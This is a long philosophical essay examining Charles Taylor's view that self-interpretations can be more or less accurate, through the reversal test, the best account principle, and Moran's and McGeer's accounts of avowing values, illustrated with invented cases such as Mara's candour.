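Each change removes one error but adds another. If removing an error were enough to make a change a gain, every change in the cycle would be a gain, and Joe would keep improving even as he returned to where he started. None of the changes passes the reversal test, because reversing any of them would also correct an error. A cycle therefore shows that Joe was wrong to regard every step as a clear gain, but it doesn't show which step he misjudged.

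In this case the whole cycle depends on the mistaken assumption that love and resentment exclude each other. Once Joe drops it, he can say he feels both, which avoids all three errors. But a cycle need not involve any error. If Joe's feelings really changed from month to month, each description could have been accurate when he gave it.

Many real changes are neither clear gains nor clear losses by this standard, because they correct one thing and get another wrong. People could weigh some errors more heavily than others, but would need a way to decide how much each matters. So even when a change removes a real error, it is sometimes too strong to call the new self-interpretation "less false".

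### Whether Joe already loved Anne

Taylor says that resentment had made it hard for Joe to recognise the strength of his love. This implies that the love was already there. If it was, Joe simply discovered a fact about himself, and his case gives us no reason to reject premise 1.

Another problem is that clearing up the confusion does not show that Joe loves Anne. Suppose Tom resents Beth and assumes that love rules out resentment. He has never asked himself whether he would love her if he didn't resent her. When he gives up the assumption and asks, he finds that he wouldn't miss her if she left. Tom and Joe have corrected the same mistake but reached opposite conclusions. The correction only stops resentment from counting against love. Joe needs other evidence that he loves Anne, such as how he feels when she is away. Taylor therefore puts too much weight on the clarification.

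These objections still allow a more modest criticism of Joe's old self-interpretation, which is that it relied on a bad reason for doubting that he loved Anne. We can make this criticism without deciding what he felt. It applies even if his love was only half formed until he acknowledged it, so that there was no definite fact about whether he loved her.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that there is an independent fact here: love and resentment are compatible. That is true, but the argument that there is nothing to get right still fails. Joe's understanding may help to constitute his love for Anne without making love and resentment incompatible in general. If his self-interpretation can be wrong because it relies on the false belief that the two are incompatible, it can be wrong even though it partly constitutes the value it concerns.

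### Conversions that feel like clarification

Taylor concedes that people who go through such changes often have only an inarticulate, intuitive confidence that they see things more clearly. This confidence is fairly safe when they look again at the elephant, because people have often confirmed a second look by touch. They have much less opportunity to check their sense that they now see themselves more clearly.

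Suppose a woman joins a church and says she now understands that she had been running away from God. Ten years later she leaves, and says she now understands that she had been running away from her fear of death. Both times, she may feel that a confusion has lifted, and she can tell the kind of story that MacIntyre asks for, which explains her earlier view and why it misled her.

*MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) argues that moving from one tradition to another can be a step towards greater intelligibility, as when the new tradition has the resources to solve a crisis in the old one. It also argues that a religious tradition's claims to truth are not always justified, because a tradition may fail to overcome its crises. To judge whether a conversion is a gain or a loss, we therefore have to look at what changed the particular person's mind.

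The woman's two general stories mirror each other, so neither passes the reversal test. More specific reasons might pass it. Suppose she joined because of letters describing a miracle, and left after learning that somebody had forged them. She could not return to her old reason for believing without forgetting or denying the forgery. She might return for other reasons, but that would not be the reverse of her leaving. If she had instead joined because she was lonely and the congregation was kind, joining would have relieved her loneliness without correcting any error.

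A flattering therapist can also offer something that looks like clarification. Suppose a father rarely sees his children and feels guilty about it. His therapist tells him that the guilt is only his mother's voice, and that he is learning to respect his needs. He feels relieved, and he seems to have corrected the error of mistaking an old fear for a duty. Then his daughter tells him that she has stopped expecting him on Sundays. If this leads him back to his earlier view, he is also correcting an error, because he had neglected what his absence was like for her. The change the therapist encouraged therefore fails the reversal test. He need not return to his earlier view entirely, since some of his guilt may have been excessive.

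Indoctrination is harder to detect because it can prevent the victim from seeing a way back. A sect that cuts its members off from their friends and supplies all their reading may make them unable to imagine a good reason to leave, so to them their conversion seems to pass the test easily. The test should therefore be whether a good defence of the reverse step exists, even if the members can't think of one. Former members and outsiders may know of defences that current members have never heard. The members' certainty is weak evidence because the sect may have produced it, just as a therapist's suggestion may produce a patient's agreement.

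### Whose standard makes it an error

Taylor says that Pete could not keep his belief once he recognised what it was. But another boy, from a farming family where the eldest has always inherited the land, might recognise the same belief in himself and keep it. He might say, "Yes, they do owe me more, and I should have said so openly." He would be as clear about himself as Pete is. Pete gives up the belief because he already rejects special privileges for the eldest. When Taylor calls this change a gain, he may only be approving of Pete's idea of fairness.

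This objection applies to some errors more than others. We can identify a contradiction without deciding which belief to give up. If Pete thinks both that birth order gives nobody a special claim and that he has one because he is the eldest, he cannot be right about both. Both boys gain by noticing the conflict, even if they resolve it differently. We can also identify Joe's confusion without approving or disapproving of what he values, because love and resentment are compatible whatever he cares about.

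Neglect depends more on a standard, since people neglect many things and only some of them matter. Taylor answers that the person must be unable to dispute the importance of what they neglected. The father already cares whether his daughter is unhappy, so nobody has to impose that concern on him. If he did not care, his critics could still condemn him, but they could not show by this argument that he had misunderstood his own values.

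Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, criticizes Taylor's hope of settling disputes between very different world views. He argues that the evidence from transitions is compatible with a thoroughgoing relativism, and that even if Taylor's arguments succeeded, they would not show that it is irrational to keep rejecting the vindicated practice. Taylor admits that some gaps between cultures may be too wide for any argument from shared commitments to bridge.

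The objection is weaker when the question is whether Pete understands himself. Pete himself accepts equality between siblings as a standard, so even a relativist who thinks it is only the custom of some modern families can agree that he failed to notice how his resentment conflicted with it. If Levy is right, the argument cannot show that Pete's standard is better than the farming family's, but it can still show that Pete had misunderstood his own commitments.

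### Moral growth through articulation

Taylor calls Pete's change moral growth, which is more than an improvement in self-knowledge. Meijer (2021), in *Articulating Better, Being Better*, explains how the two might be connected. Someone who realises that their vague agitation is envy may contrast it with a worthier motive and begin to see it as something they could outgrow. Meijer therefore thinks that people become better partly by articulating their motives better, and that becoming better helps them articulate those motives.

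He also insists that people can get this wrong. A man may pride himself on his generosity when he is acting out of spite. Another may be proud of his success as a bank robber until a friend's shame gradually convinces him that it is no achievement. The spiteful man has misdescribed his motive, but the robber may have described himself accurately and be wrong only about what deserves pride.

A transition argument can persuade the bank robber only if it starts from something he already accepts. His friend might ask how he would feel if someone robbed his parents. If he would be outraged and can't say why his own victims are different, his pride conflicts with a view he already holds. If he sincerely thinks that the strong may take what they like from anyone, his parents included, the friend has found no contradiction to remove.

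Meijer quotes Taylor's later view that, in matters of meaning, new words change what we feel, and we gain understanding through that change. This describes Pete well, but it would also describe the flattered father, so we still need to identify an error before we call the change a gain.

A gain in understanding does not always make a person better. A man who realises that he envies his brother may stop belittling him, or he may learn exactly how to hurt him. Meijer could reply that someone who understood envy fully would also feel how unworthy it is, and so would want to overcome it. This is plausible for a man who already thinks envy is beneath him, as most people do. But even if he wants to overcome his envy, he may need years of practice to do so after he has correctly named it.

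An epistemic gain can also leave people worse off. Taylor says that when people first grasp that their society is only one of many possible ones, they understand the human condition better, but may be less happy and may lose something valuable. Pete became happier when he gave up his sense of grievance, but that is not what made the change a gain. If he had discovered instead that he resented his siblings because his parents really did favour them, he might have understood himself just as well and been more miserable than before.

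## The best account principle

Even if one self-interpretation improves on another, it does not follow that anyone should believe it. Pete's new view of his family may be less false than his old grievance and still be badly wrong. Taylor offers a way of deciding what to believe in the first part of *Sources of the Self* (1989). In *Précis of Sources of the Self*, Taylor (1994) describes that part as an argument that people's understanding of their own agency is closely connected to their understanding of the good.

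Taylor's best account principle is that we should accept as real whatever we have to refer to in making the best sense of our lives, once we have reflected critically and corrected the errors we can find. He expresses this by asking what better "measure of reality" we have in human affairs (quoted in MacIntyre, 1994, *Critical Remarks on The Sources of the Self by Charles Taylor*).

### The argument for the principle

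Taylor begins with the claim that people cannot decide how to act, or explain what they and others have done, without value terms. Suppose a nurse discovers that a friend on her ward has been making dangerous mistakes. She asks whether keeping quiet would be loyal or cowardly, then reports him. The best explanation of her decision uses the same terms, that she thought it would be cowardly to say nothing. If we said only that silence made her uncomfortable, we would no longer understand what she did. Meijer quotes Taylor's claim that the vocabularies we need for explaining, justifying and deliberating all "inescapably rely on strong evaluation".

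Taylor then infers that what we cannot do without is real. People believe in electrons largely because the best explanations in physics need them, and he thinks the terms we need for understanding human lives deserve similar treatment. The word "cowardly" appears nowhere in physics, but Taylor does not see this as an objection. In *Must We Return to Moral Realism?*, the philosopher Michael Rosen quotes Taylor's reply that this only shows we cannot understand human reality in the terms of physics.

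Finally, anyone who wants to do without these terms must offer a better account of the same lives. Taylor thinks his opponents often fail to do this because they rely on the terms they reject. Utilitarians, for example, may try to reduce all motives to pleasure, but Meijer explains that they also treat benevolence as something people ought to feel, which is a strong evaluation. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing Taylor's book in The New York Review of Books in 1990, similarly complains that Bertrand Russell admired the lonely modern person who bravely faces a godless universe but had no explanation of why such bravery is worth admiring.

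The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that value terms are indispensable to the claim that they describe something real. We can explain why the nurse spoke up by saying that she believed silence was cowardly, and this explanation would be good even if she was wrong. Taylor can reply that when the nurse deliberates, she has to ask whether silence would be cowardly, not whether she believes it would be. But an assumption might be false even if people cannot deliberate without it. The argument therefore gives us only a reason to trust our value terms until someone offers a better account.

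### From goods to one person's values

Taylor argues chiefly about whether goods such as courage and benevolence are real. Even if he is right, this does not tell us what any particular person values. Love may be indispensable for understanding human lives, and Mara may still not love her father. To reach a verdict on her description of herself, we have to apply the principle to her life, and to a particular period of it, and compare her description with others that someone might seriously propose. We also need to know what a good account has to make sense of:

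- her past choices, including any she would rather forget
- her feelings, both then and since
- her regrets, and what exactly she regrets
- the testimony of people who knew her
- her own earlier descriptions of herself

The last item is on the list because, on Taylor's view, Mara's earlier understanding of her visits as a duty was part of her devotion at the time. But that understanding can still be corrected. According to Partisan Review (1996), Rorty disputed what he took to be Taylor's view, that a person's own vocabulary is always the best for understanding what they are doing. Rorty was right to reject that view, but Taylor had told interpreters to correct people's confused accounts of themselves.

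The testimony of others matters for a further reason. Renahan (2013), in *From Authenticity to Accountability*, criticises Taylor's principle for assuming that people can read their own lives with a kind of clairvoyance, and for encouraging narcissistic self-concern. Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he wants the best account to make a person accountable to others. This is mainly a moral demand, but it is also good advice about evidence, since Mara's father may know things about her evenings with him that she has never noticed.

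Mara turned down a job in Lisbon before her father's sight began to fail. She has always said that she stayed out of devotion to him, but now she wonders whether she was simply afraid of failing at the job.

| What needs explaining | "I stayed out of devotion to him" | "I was afraid of failing" |
|---|---|---|
| Choice: a year later she refused a similar job near his flat | Surprising | Expected |
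| Feeling: she was relieved when she posted the letter | Expected | Expected |
| Regret: she wishes she had found out whether she could do the work | Possible | Expected |
| Testimony: a colleague remembers her asking how many new staff the firm dismissed | Possible | Expected |
| Her own words: the letter mentions only her father | Expected | Possible, as an excuse |

Fear makes better sense of the episode. We can make the comparison more exact by asking how much likelier each fact would be if fear was her reason than if devotion was. With invented numbers, the second refusal might be four times as likely, the regret and the colleague's memory twice as likely each, the relief equally likely, and the letter half as likely. If these facts are otherwise unconnected, we can multiply the ratios:

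4 × 1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 8

If Mara first thought that one of the two accounts was right and that they were equally likely, she should now be about 89% confident that she was afraid. She may also have overlooked a third account, that she was afraid of the job and would have missed her father too.

The verdict covers only why she turned down the job. Fear of failing at work does not explain why she stays so late at her father's flat, so "I love him" may still be part of the best account of why she does.

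Mara could also get a misleading result by choosing which facts to include. If she is convinced of her devotion, she may remember every meal she cooked for her father and forget the second job. MacIntyre finds a similar circle in *Sources of the Self*, where Taylor supports his philosophical account of the modern self with a history that seems to rely on that account. MacIntyre doubts that anyone can avoid such circles entirely, but he says we have good reason to accept Taylor's interpretation only after comparing it with rivals. Mara should therefore let someone who favours the other account add to her list of facts.

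### How strong a realism the principle needs

Rosen agrees with Taylor that we should not equate what is real with what physics describes, but he denies that moral realism follows. As he reads Taylor, values exist only because human beings do. People learn about them by arguing over the best interpretation of their experience, which is unlike perception or experiment, and nothing guarantees that such arguments have one right answer. A reasonable non-realist could accept all of this, so Rosen concludes that the dispute is merely verbal.

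Rosen thinks that morality has a social basis but that people can still be objectively wrong about moral questions. He compares his position to that of Kant, who denied that we know things as they are in themselves but did not doubt that tables and chairs are real. Rosen also denies that values are up to each individual, since "no one has ever decided to love their children".

Taylor insists that once human beings exist, their values are "no more a subjective projection than what physics deals with". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks values that depend on us must be matters of opinion. Money depends on us too, and people can be wrong about how much they have in the bank. But Rosen can say the same, so this reply does not show that Taylor needs a stronger realism than Rosen's non-realism allows.

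Taylor himself wants something stronger. Meijer distinguishes Taylor's claims about moral experience from a further argument, in which he accuses naturalists of neglecting the objectivity of the good and tries "to surmount subjectivism". Smith, in *Taylor and Liberal Naturalism*, emphasises a more modest idea, that the best account should guide our view of what exists and that its vocabulary should not be restricted in advance. This makes Taylor look like a liberal naturalist, someone who believes in more than natural science describes but in nothing supernatural. Smith also raises the worry that Taylor, a Catholic, may be letting the supernatural in "through the back door".

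Burleigh (2025), in *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit*, develops a position between these, which Ruth Abbey calls presumptive realism. On this view, a good is real only if it plays a role in our best account, but playing that role does not guarantee that it is real, because a better account may leave it out. To explain how something could depend on us and still be real, Burleigh borrows the philosopher John McDowell's analogy with colour. We cannot understand what brown is without mentioning how things look, but a brown table stays brown when nobody is looking at it. Taylor suspects that the analogy makes values too insubstantial, and it seems least suited to God, whom believers do not think of as existing only in relation to human responses.

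Very little of this matters for judging what one person values. An atheist and a believer can agree that the best account of a nun's life mentions her devotion to God, although they disagree about whether God exists. They need only assume that what she has valued does not depend on what anyone now says about it. Rosen's view and Taylor's both allow for this assumption.

Abbey also asks what happens to a good when nobody values it any longer. Burleigh suggests that the question would lose its relevance, as questions about crimson would if our eyes changed so that we could not distinguish it from other reds. But the question matters within a single life. If Mara quarrels with her father and stops loving him, the best account of what she values will no longer include love, but this would not show that she never loved him. Burleigh says that a good turns out not to have been real when a better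 account replaces the one it belonged to. For a person's values, this holds only if both accounts concern the same period.

### Rorty on dropping truth

Rorty would let people keep the better description and stop asking whether it corresponds to anything. Renahan quotes Rorty's wish to "hang on to the moral impetus" while "dropping the very idea of ontology", the theory of what exists. Rorty (1994), in *Taylor on truth*, welcomes our growing willingness to treat poets as examples of how human beings can fashion themselves, rather than as people who put us in touch with something beyond ourselves. He expects that if he and Taylor argued about whether some goods rank above all others, they would end up discussing their favourite poems and novels.

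Richard Rorty gives a reason in his London Review of Books essay *The contingency of language*. The world can often settle which of two sentences is right, such as "the butler did it" and "the doctor did it". But it is hard to see how the world could settle the choice between whole vocabularies, such as St Paul's moral language and Freud's.

Given this contrast, the facts can settle Mara's question about the job, because "devotion" and "fear" both belong to her ordinary vocabulary. Her two accounts of why she stayed differ much as the accounts of the butler and the doctor do. Rorty's point applies better to Taylor's overeater, who must choose between a language of dignity and a language of health. But the overeater's response to the imagined pill that makes cake harmless would help show which language fits his struggle so far. If it is the language of dignity, he might still do better to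 think about cholesterol in future. Rorty is therefore more persuasive about which vocabulary to adopt than about which one fits what a person has already done.

Rorty also has to say what makes one description better than another. If the better description is the one that makes more sense of such things as a person's choices and regrets, he has kept Taylor's standard and given up only the word "true". If it is the one that is more helpful to live with, he seems to have no objection to helpful illusions. He did allow a cautionary use of "true", as a reminder that a better-informed audience might reject what we now accept. That gives Mara enough reason to look for the facts she has forgotten, but it also brings back much of what he hoped to drop.

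### Comforting falsehoods

Walter, a retired accountant, believes he gave up a career as a pianist to raise his children. This belief gives his working life a purpose and helps him be patient with them. In fact, the conservatoire rejected him two years before the eldest was born.

Taylor's principle requires the best account to make sense of a life by explaining what the person does, as well as by helping them find it meaningful. Walter's story helps him find his life meaningful, but it cannot explain why he became an accountant.

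Williams's review contains a useful test for such cases. Williams accepts much of Taylor's description of moral experience but thinks the experience may not mean what it seems to mean. He proposes what he calls "Feuerbach's axiom", after the German critic of religion Ludwig Feuerbach: if religion is false, "it ultimately explains nothing, and it itself needs to be explained". Likewise, a sacrifice Walter never made cannot explain anything. His belief in it can explain his patience, but we need to explain the belief, perhaps by his shame at the rejection. An account that includes both the rejection and the belief makes sense of more than Walter's own story.

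Realists about goods have to accept that many judgements about them are mistaken. MacIntyre suggests that realists can use subjectivist theories to explain what has gone wrong in these cases, but he complains that Taylor gives no criteria for when such an explanation applies. Walter's case is fairly easy, because the event he relies on never happened and we can see why he would want to believe in it. It is much harder to tell when a whole society has mistaken its wishes for a good.

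Taylor could point out that his principle applies only after we have corrected the errors we can detect. That condition rules out Walter's story if somebody finds the rejection letter. But if the letter no longer exists and nobody remembers it, the story may be the best account anyone can give even though it is false.

Walter may still be right about what he values now. Believing for thirty years that he gave up the piano for his children may have helped make him devoted to them. If so, it is true that they matter more to him than music, even though he did not give up a career for them.

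Williams also objects that Taylor asks too much of moral experience. Taylor begins with the plausible claim that we judge some things worthier than others, but soon speaks of what is incomparably higher and even "infinitely valuable". Williams replies that many people have lived quite successfully while caring only about finite things they could compare with others. Individuals can overstate their own values in the same way. If Mara says that her father matters more to her than anything else, but she regularly leaves early to see friends, the weaker claim that she loves him makes as much sense of her evenings.

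### Accounts that tie

MacIntyre's most direct objection is that there are too many ways to make sense of a life, and they involve apparently incompatible judgements about what is good. He wonders whether Taylor would choose between them by asking which claims about goods cohere best with each other. If so, Taylor would have to explain how this fits with realism, since a set of beliefs can be coherent without being true.

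Some apparent ties arise because both accounts are right. Taylor says that goods can conflict without refuting each other. If Mara visits her father out of both love and duty, the best account includes both motives.

Other ties result from missing evidence. If nobody had offered Mara the second job and her colleague had forgotten their conversation, only the relief, the regret and the letter would remain as evidence. With the invented numbers, the ratio would be 1 × 2 × ½ = 1, so the fear and devotion accounts would tie. There could still be a fact about why she turned down the job in Lisbon, but she would have no way to tell which account was right.

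The hardest ties are those that no further evidence could break. Suppose Mara would have acted and felt exactly the same whether we call her attitude "devotion" or "loyalty", and she never thought of it as one more than the other. Then the two words are equally accurate, and she may use either. "Resentment" would still be less accurate than both, so she can't describe herself however she likes.

MacIntyre also objects that, even if caring for a father and pursuing a career are both really good, choosing between them presumably expresses only a personal preference. With enough goods to choose from, the person choosing would begin to look like Sartre's chooser, who has no criteria to go by. This overstates the problem, since both goods have a claim on Mara before she chooses, as Taylor said of Sartre's student. But MacIntyre is right that she can't work out which to put first from the fact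 that both goods are real, and she may not be able to work it out from her past either.

### Truth, justification or preference

The principle gives a standard of justification, by which Mara can judge which account of herself she has most reason to believe, given what she and others can find out. It cannot be a standard of truth, because Walter's story would be false even if every trace of the rejection had disappeared. Taylor's phrase "measure of reality" fits this interpretation, since even the best measure we have can be wrong, as when a thermometer gives the wrong temperature.

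Preferring an account also doesn't make it the best one. Walter would rather believe in his sacrifice, and Mara would rather have stayed for her father's sake, but both accounts fit the facts badly. These facts also bear on the argument that there is nothing to get right. Mara's love may depend partly on how she understands it, but however she describes her past, she did refuse a job near her father's flat. Independent facts can therefore support her account of her values to a greater or lesser degree, even if what she values is not itself one of those facts. Where two accounts have equal support, the principle gives her no reason to prefer either, and what she decides to stand by may matter more than any further evidence about her past.

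## Avowing a value as a commitment

Mara reads her father his post. One January she read him a letter from the eye clinic but left out the paragraph warning that the sight in his left eye would not come back. A nurse mentioned it to him a week later. Mara apologised and told him, "I value candour. From now on I'll read you everything."

Mara's statement "I value candour" looks false as a report on the past month. But she was also committing herself to candour, so whether she was right may depend partly on what she did next. Her statement was an avowal, a first-person statement that expresses an attitude or commits the speaker to it, rather than only reporting it. People who see statements of value as avowals can accept Taylor's thesis and still reject premise 1 of the argument that there is nothing to get right. Mara's avowal helps make it true that she values candour, but it isn't enough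 on its own, so it can be wrong.

### Making up one's mind

The American philosopher Richard Moran set out this idea in a 1988 article, *Making Up Your Mind*, and developed it in his book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He agrees with Taylor that people can change their attitudes by coming to understand them differently. But he thinks the verbs Taylor favours, such as "interpret" and "articulate", obscure how this happens. A student can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt for an exercise without changing her mind about who painted it. Moran argues that a new description of a feeling likewise changes it only if the person believes the description, and that nobody can believe things at will.

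Moran also distinguishes two questions that people ask in the same words. A patient in therapy may say "I don't know what I want" because she suspects she has a desire she can't identify. Someone reading a menu usually says it because he hasn't decided. Moran calls the patient's question theoretical, and she answers it by discovering a fact about herself. The diner's question is deliberative, and he forms the desire by thinking about the food and answering the question.

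Moran borrows an observation about belief from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the world rather than your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks Mara whether she values candour, she can consider whether candour is worth caring about. One reason to care is that her father has to decide about his treatment and his flat, and he can't decide well with only half a letter to go on. If she concludes that candour matters, and her attitude follows that conclusion, she has made up her mind and can say what she values without studying her own behaviour.

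Sometimes a person's attitude doesn't follow her judgment. Moran describes a woman in analysis who accepts, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she thinks about what he did, she doesn't believe that he betrayed her. She can report the feeling, perhaps with complete accuracy, but she can't avow it, because it doesn't respond to her view of the facts.

Mara's avowal could therefore go wrong in two ways. It would be insincere if she said "I value candour" only to end an awkward conversation, without having decided whether candour matters. Or she might have decided that it matters and found that this made no difference to what she felt or wanted. She would then be sincere but mistaken, because her attitude did not respond to her reasons.

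Moran allows that some self-descriptions are true as soon as a person believes them. Someone who thinks he has mixed feelings about his job already has at least that doubt about it. But he can't become wholehearted about the job just by thinking he is, since he may have doubts he hasn't noticed. "I value candour" is more like a claim to be wholehearted.

Even a mistaken self-interpretation can help make an attitude what it is. Moran compares two people who are grateful to a benefactor. One sees gratitude as simple, and the other believes that all gratitude is mixed with resentment. They will think and act differently, and nobody could describe the second person's gratitude properly without mentioning this belief. But the belief may still be false, because he may not resent his benefactor. If Moran is right, an interpretation can partly constitute a person's state and also misdescribe it,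 contrary to the argument that there is nothing to get right.

### Objections to Moran

Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, suspects that Moran's account of the beliefs people form by deliberating is circular or leads to a regress, and that it doesn't deal well with beliefs they form in other ways. Both worries have counterparts for values. When Mara chooses candour because she values her father's independence, she can reason from his independence simply by caring about it. She doesn't first have to know that she values it and deliberate about that too, which would threaten a regress.

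The other worry is that few people ever decide to value honesty. Moran replies that an attitude need only be a possible conclusion of reasoning. Mara may have learned to value honesty from her grandmother, as long as her attitude would respond to reasons if she thought it over. Moran (2007) also answers critics who find him too rationalistic, saying that some kinds of reason are less articulate than others. For Mara, the look on her father's face when he learned about the missing paragraph could have been a reason for candour before she had any argument for it.

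*Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (Gertler 2018) defends the rival view, empiricism, on which people know their own attitudes through empirical justification. Moran replies to views of this kind by imagining someone who observes her own mind without ever making an error. She would know her attitudes as a mind-reader might know a stranger's, and her opinion of them might not affect them. The example shows that something would be missing from her life, but not that she would be inaccurate. Avowal is therefore only one way to state one's values accurately. Someone who wants to know whether a value she settled on years ago still affects how she lives would do better to look at the evidence than to rely on avowal.

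### Keeping to one's word

Victoria McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, agrees with Moran that people can speak for their attitudes because they help to shape them. But she thinks reaching a conclusion may be only the first step in shaping an attitude. A belief or desire is a complex disposition to think, speak, feel and act in certain ways, and someone may have to train herself into it after judging that she ought to have it. McGeer's example is a trainee pilot who knows that in some conditions she should trust her instruments over her own sense of how the plane is moving. Under stress she may do the opposite, so she relies on a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot.

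McGeer's account is also more social than Moran's. People understand and predict one another largely by relying on what others say about themselves, so they hold each other to what they say and learn to hold themselves to it. When a person's words and deeds don't match, she can change her behaviour, retract what she said, apologise, explain or offer an excuse. On this account, Mara's main risk of error is that, after speaking, she will fail to do what she said and then fail to put it right.

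Moran distrusts some of these methods. In a passage that McGeer quotes, he says that a desire someone produces in himself by training, drugs or the help of friends is "inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it". McGeer replies with the example of Camden Farebrother, a vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother loves Mary Garth but has promised to help young Fred Vincy win her. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let Fred ruin his chances with her. Instead he warns Fred and confesses the temptation, which makes it harder to give in. McGeer finds this admirable, and denies that needing such a device makes Farebrother any less the author of his resolution.

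McGeer is more convincing about values, because a value has to last. Mara could decide in a moment that candour matters, but valuing it includes what she does months later when she is tired. Moran's worry does apply to an extreme case. Suppose the nurse also starts reading the letters to Mara's father, and Mara reads him everything only because the nurse would expose her. Then she is avoiding embarrassment and does not value candour. It would be different if she had asked the nurse to check, knowing that she tends to hide bad news, and would keep the arrangement even if she could end it.

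Another character from *Middlemarch*, the banker Nicholas Bulstrode, shows that a person's own sense of following through is unreliable. He believes that God has chosen him as an instrument, and he acts on his conclusions without struggle. But as McGeer points out, his reasoning serves an unrecognized need to be important. He deals in stolen goods, lies, and ends up close to murder, while remaining convinced that he is serving God. If Bulstrode were the only judge of whether he had kept his commitment, he would never conclude that he had broken it. Other people, or at least a record of what he did, must also inform that judgment.

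### Acting in character

The American philosopher David Velleman explains differently why people do what they have said they will do. He thinks they want their own conduct to make sense to them, which gives them a motive to act in line with how they see themselves. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) says that people's picture of themselves is "self-fulfilling to some extent". A man who believes he is shy may be shy partly because he believes it, and a man who believes he is interested in jazz may be interested partly for the same reason.

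On this view, people are a little like authors who also have to act out their stories. When Mara reaches a painful paragraph in the clinic's next letter, she thinks of herself as someone who reads her father everything. If she skips the paragraph, she will no longer make sense to herself, so her story gives her a motive to keep reading, and by doing so she makes the story true. Velleman also treats the self-image as the standard of a person's integrity. The self-image goes wrong when it is incoherent or doesn't fit the person's experience, and in a bad case the person may feel they no longer know who they are.

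Mara could make her conduct and self-description fit again by reading the paragraph or by giving up the idea that she is candid. If she wants only a story that makes sense, "I protect people from bad news" might do just as well. Velleman's motive therefore better explains why people keep to a self-description than why they should keep to one rather than another. To decide which to keep, Mara needs to ask Moran's question about what is worth caring about.

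Some philosophers object to the idea of a self made of stories. *Literature and the Narrative Self* concludes that viewing people as characters in the stories they tell "mistakes life for art". *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves* quotes Velleman's remark that "we really are the characters whom we invent" and reviews several objections. Peter Lamarque and Galen Strawson doubt that people narrate their lives in the way this idea requires. Richard Menary points out that when a cricket ball hits his arm, the pain belongs to him and not to a collection of narratives.

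These are good reasons not to identify Mara with a character. But she doesn't need a life story to be guided by what she has said about herself, since remembering a single sentence at the right moment is enough.

### A year of candour

The year after Mara's avowal might have gone like this:

| Month | What Mara did | What she did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February | Read her father a notice saying that he was overdrawn | |
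| March | Read him a letter saying that his right eye was getting worse | |
| May | Told a friend that she had enjoyed his play, which had bored her | Rang him the next day and told him which scenes dragged |
| August | Told her father that she wasn't tired of coming so often | Admitted three weeks later that she was, and agreed with him to take Thursdays off |
| October | Told a client that she had overcharged him, though he hadn't noticed | |
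| December | Told her cousin that she was ill, to get out of a party | Nothing |

Mara was candid on three occasions and lied on three. Whether "I value candour" was true in January depends on which of two things she meant. If she meant that she thought candour worth caring about and had resolved to live by it, the statement was true then, provided she was sincere. What she did in March is good evidence of her sincerity, because she could easily have skipped the paragraph. But it did not make her sincere two months earlier, since she would have meant what she said even if she had died in February.

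If she meant that candour was already a settled part of how she lived, the statement was false in January and became true during the year, though nobody could name the day. By October it was fairly clearly true, since she gave up money to be honest with someone who would never have found out. The two meanings differ as "I'm learning Portuguese" differs from "I speak Portuguese". Someone can truthfully say the first after one lesson, but the second only if she has kept at it.

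The lie in December doesn't oblige Mara to withdraw her avowal, though she owes her cousin an apology. She should withdraw it if she stops thinking candour is worth caring about, even if she still tells the truth out of habit. She should also withdraw it if she still praises candour but has lied freely for months and no longer tries to correct herself. "I'd like to be more candid" would then be nearer the truth. If she comes to think white lies about plays and parties are harmless, she should narrow the avowal to candour about things people need to know.

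Withdrawing an avowal doesn't imply that it was never true, any more than the end of a friendship implies that the two people were never friends. But if Mara had spoken only to placate her father, she would have to admit that she hadn't meant what she said.

### Weakness of will

People often act against what they value, so someone can value candour and still lie. A theory on which every failure to follow through proved indifference, and so made the avowal false, would leave no room for weakness of will. Counting lapses isn't enough to distinguish weakness of will from indifference. A colleague of Mara's might also have told the truth on three awkward occasions out of six, but only when lying would have been more trouble.

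What Mara did after lying is more informative. Suppose that people who value candour but are weak correct 60% of their lies before anyone catches them, and that people who don't value it correct 10%. Mara corrected two lies out of three. With these invented numbers, that is

(0.6² × 0.4) / (0.1² × 0.9) = 16

times as likely if she values candour. The corrections would count for less if she had expected the truth to come out anyway. It also matters whether she takes steps to avoid lying again, as she did when she and her father agreed on her free evenings, which removed one reason to pretend.

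Apologising is easy, so a person could try to maintain an avowal of honesty by apologising after every lie. McGeer therefore has good reason to include changes in behaviour in her list of repairs. If Mara told her father the same lie every August and confessed it every September, he would be right to doubt her by the third year.

Moran describes two ways of evading a commitment, using Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. At the gaming table, the gambler finds that yesterday's resolution has force only if he still stands by it. He could evade this by saying that his record makes another lapse likely and that others should plan accordingly, as though he were forecasting someone else's behaviour. He could also declare a fresh start and ignore his record. Mara would make the first mistake if she told her father, "I value candour, but I'll probably lie to you again by summer,"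 and left it at that. She would make the second if she told him to forget about January. Farebrother avoids both because he predicts his own weakness in order to guard against it.

### Living up to someone else's description

People can also live up to a description that others have imposed on them. Suppose Dora's parents have always called her the generous one. She lends her brothers money whenever they ask, and if she hesitates, she feels guilty and apologises. She does everything McGeer asks of someone who keeps her word, and her self-image fits her conduct, as Velleman would want. Yet she may never have asked herself whether these loans are worth making.

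Suppose Dora does ask, and concludes that her brothers would be better off without the money. If she still can't refuse them, her generosity is like the feeling of betrayal that Moran's patient could report but not avow. It is a fact about her, but she would be wrong to present it as something she stands for. Suppose instead she concludes that people who are short of money deserve help, and begins lending to a neighbour whom her parents dislike. Then "I value generosity" is accurate, even though the description came from her parents. Most people learn their values from someone, so the origin of a description isn't enough to discredit it.

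Dora's ability to give reasons doesn't settle which case is hers, since people who have come to accept a false record of their views can argue fluently for the views recorded there. Her helping the neighbour is better evidence, because nobody expects it of her and it earns her no praise at home.

Endorsing a standard doesn't guarantee that it is right either. McGeer considers American soldiers who tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, despite their own anxiety or revulsion. Such people may treat their misgivings as a weakness and work hard to overcome them, much as Huck blames himself for failing to hand over Jim. McGeer says they go wrong in what they decide, not in how they carry it out. She adds that persistent reluctance may be a sign of something they ought to consider, though it isn't always.
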